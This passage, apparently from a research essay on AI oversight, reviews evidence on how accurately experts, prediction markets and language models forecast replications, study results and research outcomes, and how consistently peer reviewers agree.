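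This optimism compounds across findings. Suppose a hypothesis asserts 20 independent findings like these, and a judge gives each a probability of 0.63 when the true figure is 0.49. The judge will overrate the whole hypothesis by about five nats, a factor of 150. Most statements in a textbook are more likely to be true than a new result in psychology, so a judge has less room to overrate them.

### The SCORE program

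DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a much larger effort called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). Two teams forecast whether findings from about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioral sciences would replicate. The teams were Replication Markets, which ran surveys and markets, and repliCATS. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications with large enough samples.

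| | Replication Markets: median (range) | repliCATS: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Correct | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

Guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5. Each figure comes with a range because there are many ways to combine individual judgments into one forecast. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset alone includes 38 such methods.

The program's press release, Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives success rates of 76% and 78%, which it attributes to the "best performing metric". These match the top of each range. Nobody could have known in advance which version would do best, so the medians are a better guide to how accurate new forecasts would be. The differences are also small. With 37 replications, one more correct forecast raises the rate from 73% to 76%, and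 four more raise it from 68% to 78%. Chance alone could move a figure like 73% by about 14 points in either direction.

The New York Times (2026) reported that SCORE's experts correctly predicted about three-quarters of the outcomes in a larger set of 132 replications. None of these figures measures calibration, so they don't show whether the forecasters were again too optimistic.

In an earlier repliCATS study, Wintle, Smith and colleagues found that participants correctly classified 84% of claims, but there were only 25 claims, and the replications had already taken place. Participants who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate, and the more accurate participants more often mentioned the size of the effect and the reputation of the field when giving their reasons.

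### Where forecasters did worse

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to classic findings about social psychology and decision making. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, and survey averages at 0.26. Both methods correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes, or 64%. The markets predicted a replication rate of 70% and the surveys 65%, both again higher than the actual rate, which was 57%.

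The Brier scores were 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the survey. A forecast of 57% for every finding, which was the share that replicated, would also have scored about 0.24. With so few findings, the true correlation for the markets could be from 0.07 to 0.69, so this study doesn't contradict the earlier ones. Eight of the forecasts were also harder than usual, because success depended on several results at once.

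Forecasts are not always too optimistic. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used market prices to choose which of 41 studies to repeat. The 26 chosen studies had an average price of 58.5%, and 14 of them (54%) replicated.

Marcoci and colleagues describe two other studies in which people forecast poorly. In one, experts who had published about 90 papers each on average predicted whether replications of five mouse experiments from cancer research would give significant results. None of the experiments replicated, and only 30% of the predictions were right. In the other, researchers forecast the results of 22 tests of whether an established theory would hold in a new setting. Surveys and markets were both right half of the time, no better than chance. The second task is more like using a long hypothesis, since people would rely on Z to label cases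 that differ from those in the training set.

### Whether experience helps

Marcoci and colleagues also compared beginners with more experienced judges on social science claims from COVID-19 preprints (papers that had not been through peer review). The 88 beginners were mostly undergraduates, and the 98 experienced participants were mostly graduate students and researchers. The experienced group had published an average of eight papers each and scored nearly twice as high as the beginners on a quiz about statistics and research practices.

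The researchers obtained 29 replications with adequate samples. After discussion, groups of experienced judges correctly predicted the outcome for 64% of the claims, and groups of beginners did so for 66%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would also have been right 66% of the time, because 19 of the 29 did. The average forecasts, 65% for the experienced judges and 69% for the beginners, were close to the actual rate. Both kinds of judge therefore estimated the overall replication rate well but had very little ability to tell which claims would replicate.

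Discussion made the beginners' groups more accurate than the 59% they started with, but the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 69% to 64%. Neither quiz scores nor experience of studying research methods predicted who would be accurate.

People may not know when they are the expert. Dreber and colleagues asked their participants to rate their own expertise on each topic. Giving more weight to those who claimed more expertise lowered the survey's accuracy from 58% to 50%. Barnes's argument depends on people knowing when to defer, and this result is some evidence that they don't.

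### How machines compare

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the teams designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the overall spread of the experts' judgments fairly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Imitative generalisation also trains networks to imitate people's judgments of plausibility, and those networks could fail in the same way.

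In its 2025–26 competition, the Center for Open Science gave teams the text of each claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams could use language models or any other automated method. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that all ten teams in the first round did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The 20% of claims with the highest scores were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than the 20% with the lowest.

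COS then released the outcomes for the teams to train on. In the second round, COS found that about 78% of the highest-scored claims replicated, compared with about 33% of the lowest-scored. All 15 teams beat the 50% baseline, and the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. SCORE's human forecasters achieved a higher AUC, but on different claims. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which covers both rounds, reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

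The poorly calibrated forecasts in the third round were about claims from a different source, a project on health behavior. People who judge hypotheses in an unfamiliar field may well be poorly calibrated too.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simple trading programs on 402 past replications and let them trade alongside researchers in a market on 30 new claims. When the programs traded alone, every price ended between 0.61 and 0.76, so the forecast was that all 30 claims would replicate, which was correct for 17 of them.

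When people traded alongside the programs, prices ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, but they were right for only 16 claims. These mixed markets had a lower average error than the programs alone in four of the six fields, and Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that they usually do at least as well. But the final prices in both kinds of market give a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always predicting 50%. Markets with only people, which covered 15 of the claims, scored 0.24.

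### How far a p-value gets you

Forecasters don't need a good sense of plausibility if they can predict replications from the original statistics. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 34 of the 46 findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (74%), compared with 16 of the other 57 (28%). Someone who predicted that only the findings in the first group would replicate would have been right about 75 of the 103, as many as the markets were. The cutoff came from an earlier proposal for a stricter standard of significance, so nobody chose it to fit these results.

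A more careful formula does about as well. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used a field's published results to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. From that estimate and a finding's p-value, they estimated which true effects probably lay behind the finding and how often a replication of the planned size would succeed.

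| Field | Brier score: markets | Brier score: formula |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| All 70 findings (fields weighted equally) | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The formula uses no information about what a finding claims. It would treat a study of telepathy and a study of memory the same way if they came from the same field and had the same p-value. But it does contain a prior, the spread of true effects in the field, which comes from data rather than anyone's judgment. This kind of formal prior is more practical than description length, but it requires many similar findings, and there is no comparable collection of chemistry textbooks or theories about epidemics.

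In the COVID-19 study, trading also didn't clearly improve accuracy. The market opened at prices based on p-values, which were correct for 76% of the 29 claims. The final prices, after people had traded, were correct for 69%, a difference of only two claims.

These results don't prove that forecasters ignore plausibility. Most traders whom Chakravorti and colleagues surveyed after the mixed markets said they had relied on their prior beliefs about whether the claim would replicate. Two methods can also be equally accurate but right about different findings, and the markets beat the formula in social science. A better test would be whether people can tell which of several findings with the same p-value will replicate.

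The closest thing to such a test is *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, which set out to measure how far replication success depends on "intuitive plausibility". In the study, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. About half read only a short description of each study and were right 59% of the time. The rest were also told how strong the original evidence was and were right 67% of the time.

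If errors are equally common in both directions, an answer that is right 59% of the time is worth 0.36 nats, and one that is right 67% of the time is worth 0.71. So plausibility alone gave these people some information, but only about as much as the strength of the evidence added. A single person's answer is a weak signal, and averaging many people's answers would probably give a stronger one. Experts who saw only the description might also do better, but the COVID-19 results give little reason to expect a large difference.

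### Recovering a prior from a market price

Dreber and colleagues tried to work backward from prices to the traders' priors. They distinguish three probabilities that a hypothesis is true: p0 before the original study, p1 after it, and p2 after the replication. If the hypothesis is true, a replication succeeds with a probability equal to its power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If it is false, the replication can still succeed by luck. The market price should therefore be

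price = p1 × power + (1 − p1) × chance of a lucky success

Suppose the price is 0.55, the replication has a power of 0.90, and the chance that it succeeds if the hypothesis is false is 0.025. Solving for p1 gives 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the original study had a power of 0.75 and a 0.05 chance of a false positive, its significant result was 15 times as probable if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. Dividing the odds by 15 removes the effect of that study and gives prior odds of 0.1 to 1, so p0 is about 0.09.

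That is close to what Dreber and colleagues found. For their 44 psychology findings, p0 had a median of 8.8% and ranged from 0.7% to 66%, a spread of more than five nats. The median rose to 56% after the original study, then rose to 98% for the findings that replicated and fell to 6.3% for those that failed. Dreber and colleagues suggest that p0 was so low because top journals prefer surprising results.

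These are the closest thing in this research to expert priors, but nobody stated them. The calculation assumes that traders updated correctly on the original study, so any mistake they made in reading the evidence ends up in p0. In the example, if the price had matched the share of findings that actually replicated, 0.39, p0 would have been under 5% instead of 9%. The result also depends on the power of the original study, which is hard to know. If the power was 0.30 instead of 0.75, the same price of 0.55 implies a p0 of 20%. The calculation would produce a prior for each finding even if traders had judged every finding purely by its p-value.

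Predicting whether a finding will replicate is also different from judging whether a hypothesis is true. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a one-in-four chance that a replication of the same size will succeed, but only a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. Most such effects are probably real but too small for a study of that size to detect reliably. A forecaster could correctly predict that a replication will fail but be wrong to think the effect doesn't exist. Even when an effect does replicate, the original explanation for it may be wrong, which matters a great deal when judging explanatory hypotheses.

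## Forecasting the results of new studies and research ideas

People forecasting the results of a new study have no p-value to rely on. They predict the results from the study's plan, so their answers depend more on what they already believe about the world. Thousands of people have made such forecasts about social science studies, and the forecasts were informative. In AI research, experts who predicted which of two ideas would work better did no better than chance. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

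### Forecasts of 100 social science studies

Researchers can post a study on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that opened in 2020, and ask people to predict its results. Most of these surveys take 5 to 20 minutes. In one, forecasters predicted how much a "head" or "heart" prompt would change people's willingness to take a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $15. In another, they predicted how much the price of a laptop repair would depend on which script the customer followed.

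In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed the first 100 projects, posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters expected larger effects on average than the studies found, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect. A researcher choosing between two treatments would have had good reason to pick the one with the higher forecast, while expecting a smaller effect than forecast.

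Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's own field didn't help. This weakens the case for having epidemiologists rate theories about epidemics. However, a reader without the relevant training may not understand a long technical hypothesis at all, whereas anyone can understand a question about the price of a laptop repair.

People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt (2025), drawing on the platform's ability to follow the same people across studies, reports that overconfident forecasters account for this result. This suggests that some people are habitually overconfident, but it doesn't show that a given person does worse on the questions they feel surest about. Giving more weight to confident forecasters would have made the forecasts worse, much as giving more weight to self-declared experts did in the psychology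 replication survey.

Past accuracy was a better guide. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated repeat forecasters also did better than other users, but repeat forecasters in general did not, so practice alone doesn't explain the panel's success. Nobody has tested whether this forecasting skill carries over to long hypotheses, but if it does, an oversight scheme could choose its judges by their record on questions with known answers.

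Forecasters can stay optimistic even when they have a specific reason not to be. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports an experiment in which some forecasters learned that a small pilot of the trial they were forecasting had found no effect. Even these forecasters were unrealistically optimistic about the full trial.

### Behavioral scientists against simple rules

A forecast can contain information and still be less accurate than a crude rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared predictions by 640 behavioral scientists in five studies with rules that require no expertise. In three of the studies, the scientists predicted the effects of nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a reworded message. The rule for these studies was to predict that no nudge would have any effect.

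| | Gym visits per week | Flu vaccinations per 100 people | Trials by two US nudge units (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Average actual effect | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Squared error of individual scientists | 6.0 | 64 | 55 |
| Lowest possible squared error of their average | 5.4 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Squared error of predicting no effect | 0.03 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

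The fourth row follows from Bowen's estimates of bias. The average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average forecast plus the spread of individual forecasts around that average. Averaging removes the spread but leaves any bias that the forecasters share. In the gym study the shared bias was 2.32 visits a week, so the squared error of the average forecast can't be less than 2.32², or 5.4. In the other two studies, averaging could have removed most of the error, but the average would probably still have lost to the assumption that nothing works. (The flu estimates are very uncertain.)

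This is compatible with what DellaVigna and Vivalt found. Suppose three treatments have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, and forecasters predict 3, 6 and 9. They have ranked the treatments perfectly, but their average squared error is 18.7, compared with 4.7 for predicting zero every time. Dividing every forecast by three would make them exactly right. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend that researchers correct forecasts in a similar way, by shrinking them and giving more weight to people with a good record. But researchers need results from many similar studies to know how much to shrink, and no such results exist for long hypotheses.

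The optimism could come from a poor prior or from overestimating how much a true hypothesis would change the result. Suppose a nudge either does nothing or raises the target behavior by 6 percentage points. A forecast of 5.0 points then implies an 83% chance that the nudge works, while the actual average of 1.6 implies 27%, a difference of 2.6 nats in log odds. But someone who correctly gives the nudge a 27% chance of working would make the same forecast if they thought a working nudge adds about 19 points. We therefore can't tell from a single forecast of the result whether the forecaster's prior or their expected effect size is wrong.

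Bowen suggests that forecasters focus on the treatment and forget the other things that affect whether someone goes to the gym, such as work, weather and mood. A person reading a long hypothesis could similarly forget causes that the hypothesis leaves out.

In the fourth study, online workers scored points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 incentives. Economists saw how many points people scored for no pay, for 1 cent per 100 points and for 10 cents per 100 points, then predicted the other 15 results. Bowen's rule drew straight lines between the three known results and assumed that only the expected payment matters. It left out risk aversion, impatience and every other tendency that behavioral economists study.

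The economists' typical error was about 223 points. The rule's was also 223, or 186 in a version that assumed people work as hard for the Red Cross as for themselves, though that advantage could be chance. The economists correctly expected impatience to lower people's scores when they were paid two weeks late, but they predicted a drop of 71 points and the actual drop was 25. Someone rating a hypothesis made up of real psychological tendencies might similarly overestimate the effect of every one of them.

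Bowen scored the economists' forecasts individually, which makes them look less accurate than scoring their average would. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, who ran the key-pressing study, found that the average of the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. That average would probably have been more accurate than the straight lines too.

Experience may help a little. Scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for those who had run none. Bowen could not rule out that this difference was due to chance, and even the experienced group was clearly too optimistic. He notes that researchers tend to study questions without obvious answers, so these tasks were probably harder than most predictions about behavior.

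### Language models forecasting economic experiments

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models without internet access to predict the effects in recent studies from the plans researchers had registered. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials. To keep the models from recalling answers from their training data, Vivalt used results that came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

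The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical variation between people on the outcome. Its average squared error was 0.021. Always predicting zero would have given an average squared error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. In the nudge studies, individual scientists' squared errors were at least seven times as large as those from always predicting zero. The scientists and the model forecast different studies, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the best models have largely avoided the optimism that made people's raw forecasts less accurate than predicting zero.

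The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Human forecasts on the prediction platform showed the opposite pattern, in which greater confidence went with larger errors.

Forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer study plans, though the strength of the relationship varied. Extra length works differently in a study plan than in a hypothesis, because the forecaster can accept the plan's description of the participants' treatment as true.

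Vivalt also cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions about future events. Barnes's option of adopting a network's prior now looks valuable for forecasting experiments. But the people who most need to defer may be the overconfident ones, who are the least likely to do so.

### Which of two research ideas will work

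Choosing between hypotheses differs from forecasting the size of an effect because it requires judging which of two detailed proposals is better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, wrote a detailed summary of each without its results, and asked which had performed better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. A pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

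Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. Most had published on their assigned topic. They judged the pairs on that topic, spending an average of nine minutes on each pair.

| | Correct out of 45 pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterward | 27 | 60.0% |
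| Language model trained on past results | 29 | 64.4% |

With only 45 pairs, chance can move a score by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 63%. The model's lead of seven pairs could also be due to chance. Two equally good forecasters whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

The 60.0% gives no reason to think that any of the experts could do the task. Wen and colleagues present it as a ceiling on what people could achieve, because they picked the best of five experts on each topic using the same pairs. Picking the best this way produces a high score even when nobody has any skill. If five people toss coins for nine pairs each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

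The pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues in one place call them a "challenging" subset of their test set, and elsewhere say only that they sampled between 6 and 12 pairs per topic. If they deliberately chose difficult pairs, the experts' score is weak evidence of how well experts would do on a typical one. The trained model's results also suggest that these pairs were harder, since it got 77% of the full set of 1,585 right but only 64.4% of these 45.

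The model faced a stricter test than the people. It answered each question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and got no credit if its two answers disagreed. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before its special training. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. If it gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, for instance, it would have been right on 65% of those.

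Training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs made the difference. Having the model learn from its own written reasoning didn't help. A researcher might see the results of a few dozen such comparisons up close in a whole career, so the experts may have done poorly partly because they get so little feedback. People who judge long hypotheses would get even less.

### Ideas that look sophisticated

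Wen and colleagues also selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea failed. The experts often chose that idea, while the trained model mostly didn't. This fits the earlier finding that padding a review raises its ratings, though here the choices had a right answer.

Because the test includes only pairs in which the complex idea lost, even a slight preference for mathematics will look like a serious fault. The same preference would have raised the experts' scores on pairs in which the complex idea won. To tell whether experts give mathematics too much credit, we would need their accuracy on both kinds of pairs. Wen and colleagues report both figures for the model, which was right on 80% of the pairs in which the winner was more mathematical and 74% of those in which the loser was.

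Other features biased the model's predictions more. It was right 81% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialized one, with detailed mechanisms for a particular problem, but only 62% of the time when the losing idea was. The model came to favor detailed mechanisms even though it learned from real outcomes, so a network that learns from people's ratings, as in imitative generalisation, would probably favor them too.

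### A larger follow-up

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list how methods score on a benchmark. They trained a small model (8 billion parameters) on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others, again giving no credit for answers that changed with the order of the pair. The table compares this model with GPT-5, a far larger model without this training.

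| Gap between the ideas' benchmark scores | Trained small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 71% | 62% |
| About 2 | 86% | 61% |
| About 3 | 85% | 56% |
| All test pairs | 77% | 61% |
| Benchmarks from other fields, any gap | 46% | 46% |

A forecaster with good judgment should find it easier to choose between two ideas when one is much better. This was mostly true of the trained model, but not of GPT-5. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, training raised the small model's score from 4% to 46%, but it no longer beat GPT-5. Another version, trained to reason before answering, scored slightly higher in those fields, at 49%. So part of what the small model learned was probably specific to language processing.

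Some of the trained models' success may have come from favoring newer ideas. Newer methods usually beat older ones on a leaderboard, and most of the models favored the newer idea on the easiest pairs. One version trained to give reasons was right 71% of the time overall, but its reasons were often superficial. It sometimes called an idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. A person checking the model's judgment would learn little from such explanations about why it was right.

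Even an answer that is right 77% of the time is only modest evidence about which idea is better. If errors are equally common in both directions, it provides 1.2 nats, less than half of what the baker got from the flat loaf.

### How ratings change once someone does the work

Experts can also rate ideas before and after somebody tries them. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than 100 natural language processing researchers write or review research ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know where each idea came from, rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas.

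In a follow-up published in 2025, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether a human or an AI had come up with the idea. Compared with the original ratings, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the human-written ones. The AI system's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

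The size of the reviewers' error depended on who wrote the idea, so their ranking of the ideas was wrong. Overrating every idea by the same amount would have preserved the ranking. If an oversight scheme has people compare AI-written hypotheses with human-written ones, they could therefore favor the AI-written ones for no good reason.

The ratings are not probabilities, however, and the second group of reviewers judged something different from the first. A paper can score badly because the experiment was dull or the write-up was poor, and the person who carried out the idea may have changed it along the way. The study is also small because each project takes so much work. Wen and colleagues, who tested their model on 35 of the finished projects, report that each took 103 hours on average. In 21 of 33 cases (64%), the model correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline.

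### Choosing experiments when feedback is available

Researchers rarely have to settle a question by judgment alone, because they can try something, look at the result and change course. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialized chip.

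Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, after reading up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, typically reached the same score in less than half the computing time. This made it 2.3 times as efficient, though the true figure could be from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

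The experts were better at telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

Success on these problems doesn't require a good prior, because a researcher who starts with a bad hunch can find out within a few hours and drop it. A second test in the same study comes closer to measuring how well models judge plausibility. For 1,173 experiments from four of the problems, models read a description of the experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the series and their scores, and predicted the new score.

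Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the series. If scores had typically changed by two points and the prediction was off by one, the error was 0.5. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.61. Even perfect knowledge would leave an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The models had closed about half of the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at roughly 0.41.

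Models that choose experiments better than the best human experts still make predictions that are only halfway between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn expect gradual progress, with models closing 90% of the gap around 2030 if the trend continues. No people took the prediction test, so we can't tell from it how experts would have compared.

The efficiency scores also depend on clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested were about half as efficient, though this could be chance, given so few problems. A search for the best Z provides feedback on how well each candidate fits the training data, but not on whether people's priors are right.

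### Why the two fields look so different

The forecasts on the prediction platform covered treatments ranging from large cash grants to small changes in wording. Knowing that some kinds of treatment usually have larger effects than others is enough to produce a correlation between forecasts and results. In Wen and colleagues' test, both ideas in a pair aimed at the same goal and appeared in the same published paper. Researchers had already discarded the obviously bad ideas, so the experts had to choose between two serious ones.

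A correlation and a percentage of correct choices are also on different scales, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. If forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance of putting two randomly chosen cases in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.5 means getting 67% of pairs right, and 0.3 means 60%. Forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 would count as informative, but they could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74% on a test of 45 pairs. The experts' 48.9% is within that range. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the experts were not highly accurate, but it doesn't rule out some ability.

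The number of judges matters too. The platform's first 100 projects included 1,482 key questions, so each question drew about 36 forecasts, while only five experts judged each pair of AI ideas. If each judge picks the better idea 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five judges will be right 59% of the time, and a majority vote of 35 will be right 72% of the time.

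Larger panels help only if people's shared opinion leans toward the truth. The AI experts agreed with the majority on their panel 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote is part of it. The experts therefore shared only a slight tendency to choose the same ideas, perhaps partly from a preference for complicated mathematics, and on these 45 pairs that tendency didn't lead them toward the better idea.

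## How far reviewers of the same document agree

Journals and funders usually have several experts read and score a whole paper or proposal before they publish or fund it. Peer review has therefore produced the largest record of qualified people independently judging the same long argument. The record rarely shows which reviewers were right, but how often they disagree limits how accurate they could have been.

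### What disagreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two judges each say which of two hypotheses is more plausible, and one answer is correct. Whenever the judges differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If they differ on 30% of the pairs, their error rates must average at least 15%, and more if they are sometimes both wrong. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they agree is

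p² + (1 − p)²

Low agreement doesn't prove that judges know nothing. With 70% agreement, each judge is right about 82% of the time. Even with 53% agreement, which is barely better than tossing coins, each judge can be right 62% of the time.

High agreement among reviewers does not show that their judgments are accurate. In a study by Wen and colleagues, AI experts sided with their panel's majority three times out of four, yet the majority did no better than chance.

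When judges give scores instead of choosing, inter-rater reliability limits how accurate they can be. If reviewers' individual errors are random, the correlation between one reviewer's score and the true quality can't exceed the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.30 allows a correlation of at most 0.55.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chose about 170 of 1,678 submissions for this. They split the reviewers at random but divided the senior reviewers by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In a larger version in 2021, the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and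 colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The chance figures assume that both committees accept papers at random at the actual acceptance rate, which was 22.7% in 2021. Two such committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, against 38.7% by chance.

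A second committee would have accepted only 14.9% of the papers that the first rejected, but would have rejected half of those that the first accepted. Most of this difference exists because committees reject most papers, not because they recognize bad papers better than good ones. Random decisions would have produced figures of 23% and 77%, and each actual figure is about 35% lower than its random equivalent.

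Committees did worse at picking out the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3. They disagreed only 8% less than they would have by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this choice is more subjective because it also depends on how many people a paper would interest. But an oversight scheme that searches for the single best Z needs judges who can tell the top candidates apart.

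Many of the split decisions were close calls. The conference later asked the senior reviewers of these papers about the disagreement. In 48% of responses, they said the paper could have gone either way; in 45%, that their own committee was right; and in 7%, that the other committee was right. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

The correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose after authors replied and reviewers conferred, from 0.575 to 0.586. In 50 cases, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher score, which may have kept the scores from converging more.

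More careful reading might not remove the disagreement either. In a companion survey, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which of two papers was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers far better than any reviewer did.

### Reliability across journals and funders

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts. In studies that measured agreement on decisions, the average kappa was 0.17, which means that agreement was 17% of the way from chance to perfect.

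Larger studies tended to find lower reliability, and a method that gives more weight to larger studies yields an average of 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high reliability deserve less trust than reports of low reliability.

Grant reviewers agree about as little. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analyzed 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund and found that the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.26. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites figures of 0.19 to 0.23 from other funders.

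In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported even less agreement when they re-created the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the differences in quality were probably small.

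Reliability depends on how much the documents differ as well as on the reviewers. Suppose documents contribute 30 units of variance to the scores and reviewers contribute 70, so reliability is 0.30. If removing the weak documents shrinks the documents' contribution to 5 units, reliability falls to 5/75, or about 0.07, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Not all studies find low agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European research program, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. Reviewers who give every proposal between 85 and 95 points out of 100 can't be more than ten points apart, even if they rank the proposals at random, so scores that agree closely may still have low reliability.

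In the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. In predictions published before they analyzed the data, they expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed slightly more. Reviewers who had to read an application in depth disagreed slightly less than others. Most of the effects were small.

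Stable habits, such as a reviewer's tendency to depart from everyone else's scores, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Another 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others did. More than half remained unexplained. Excluding a few eccentric reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect only modest gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

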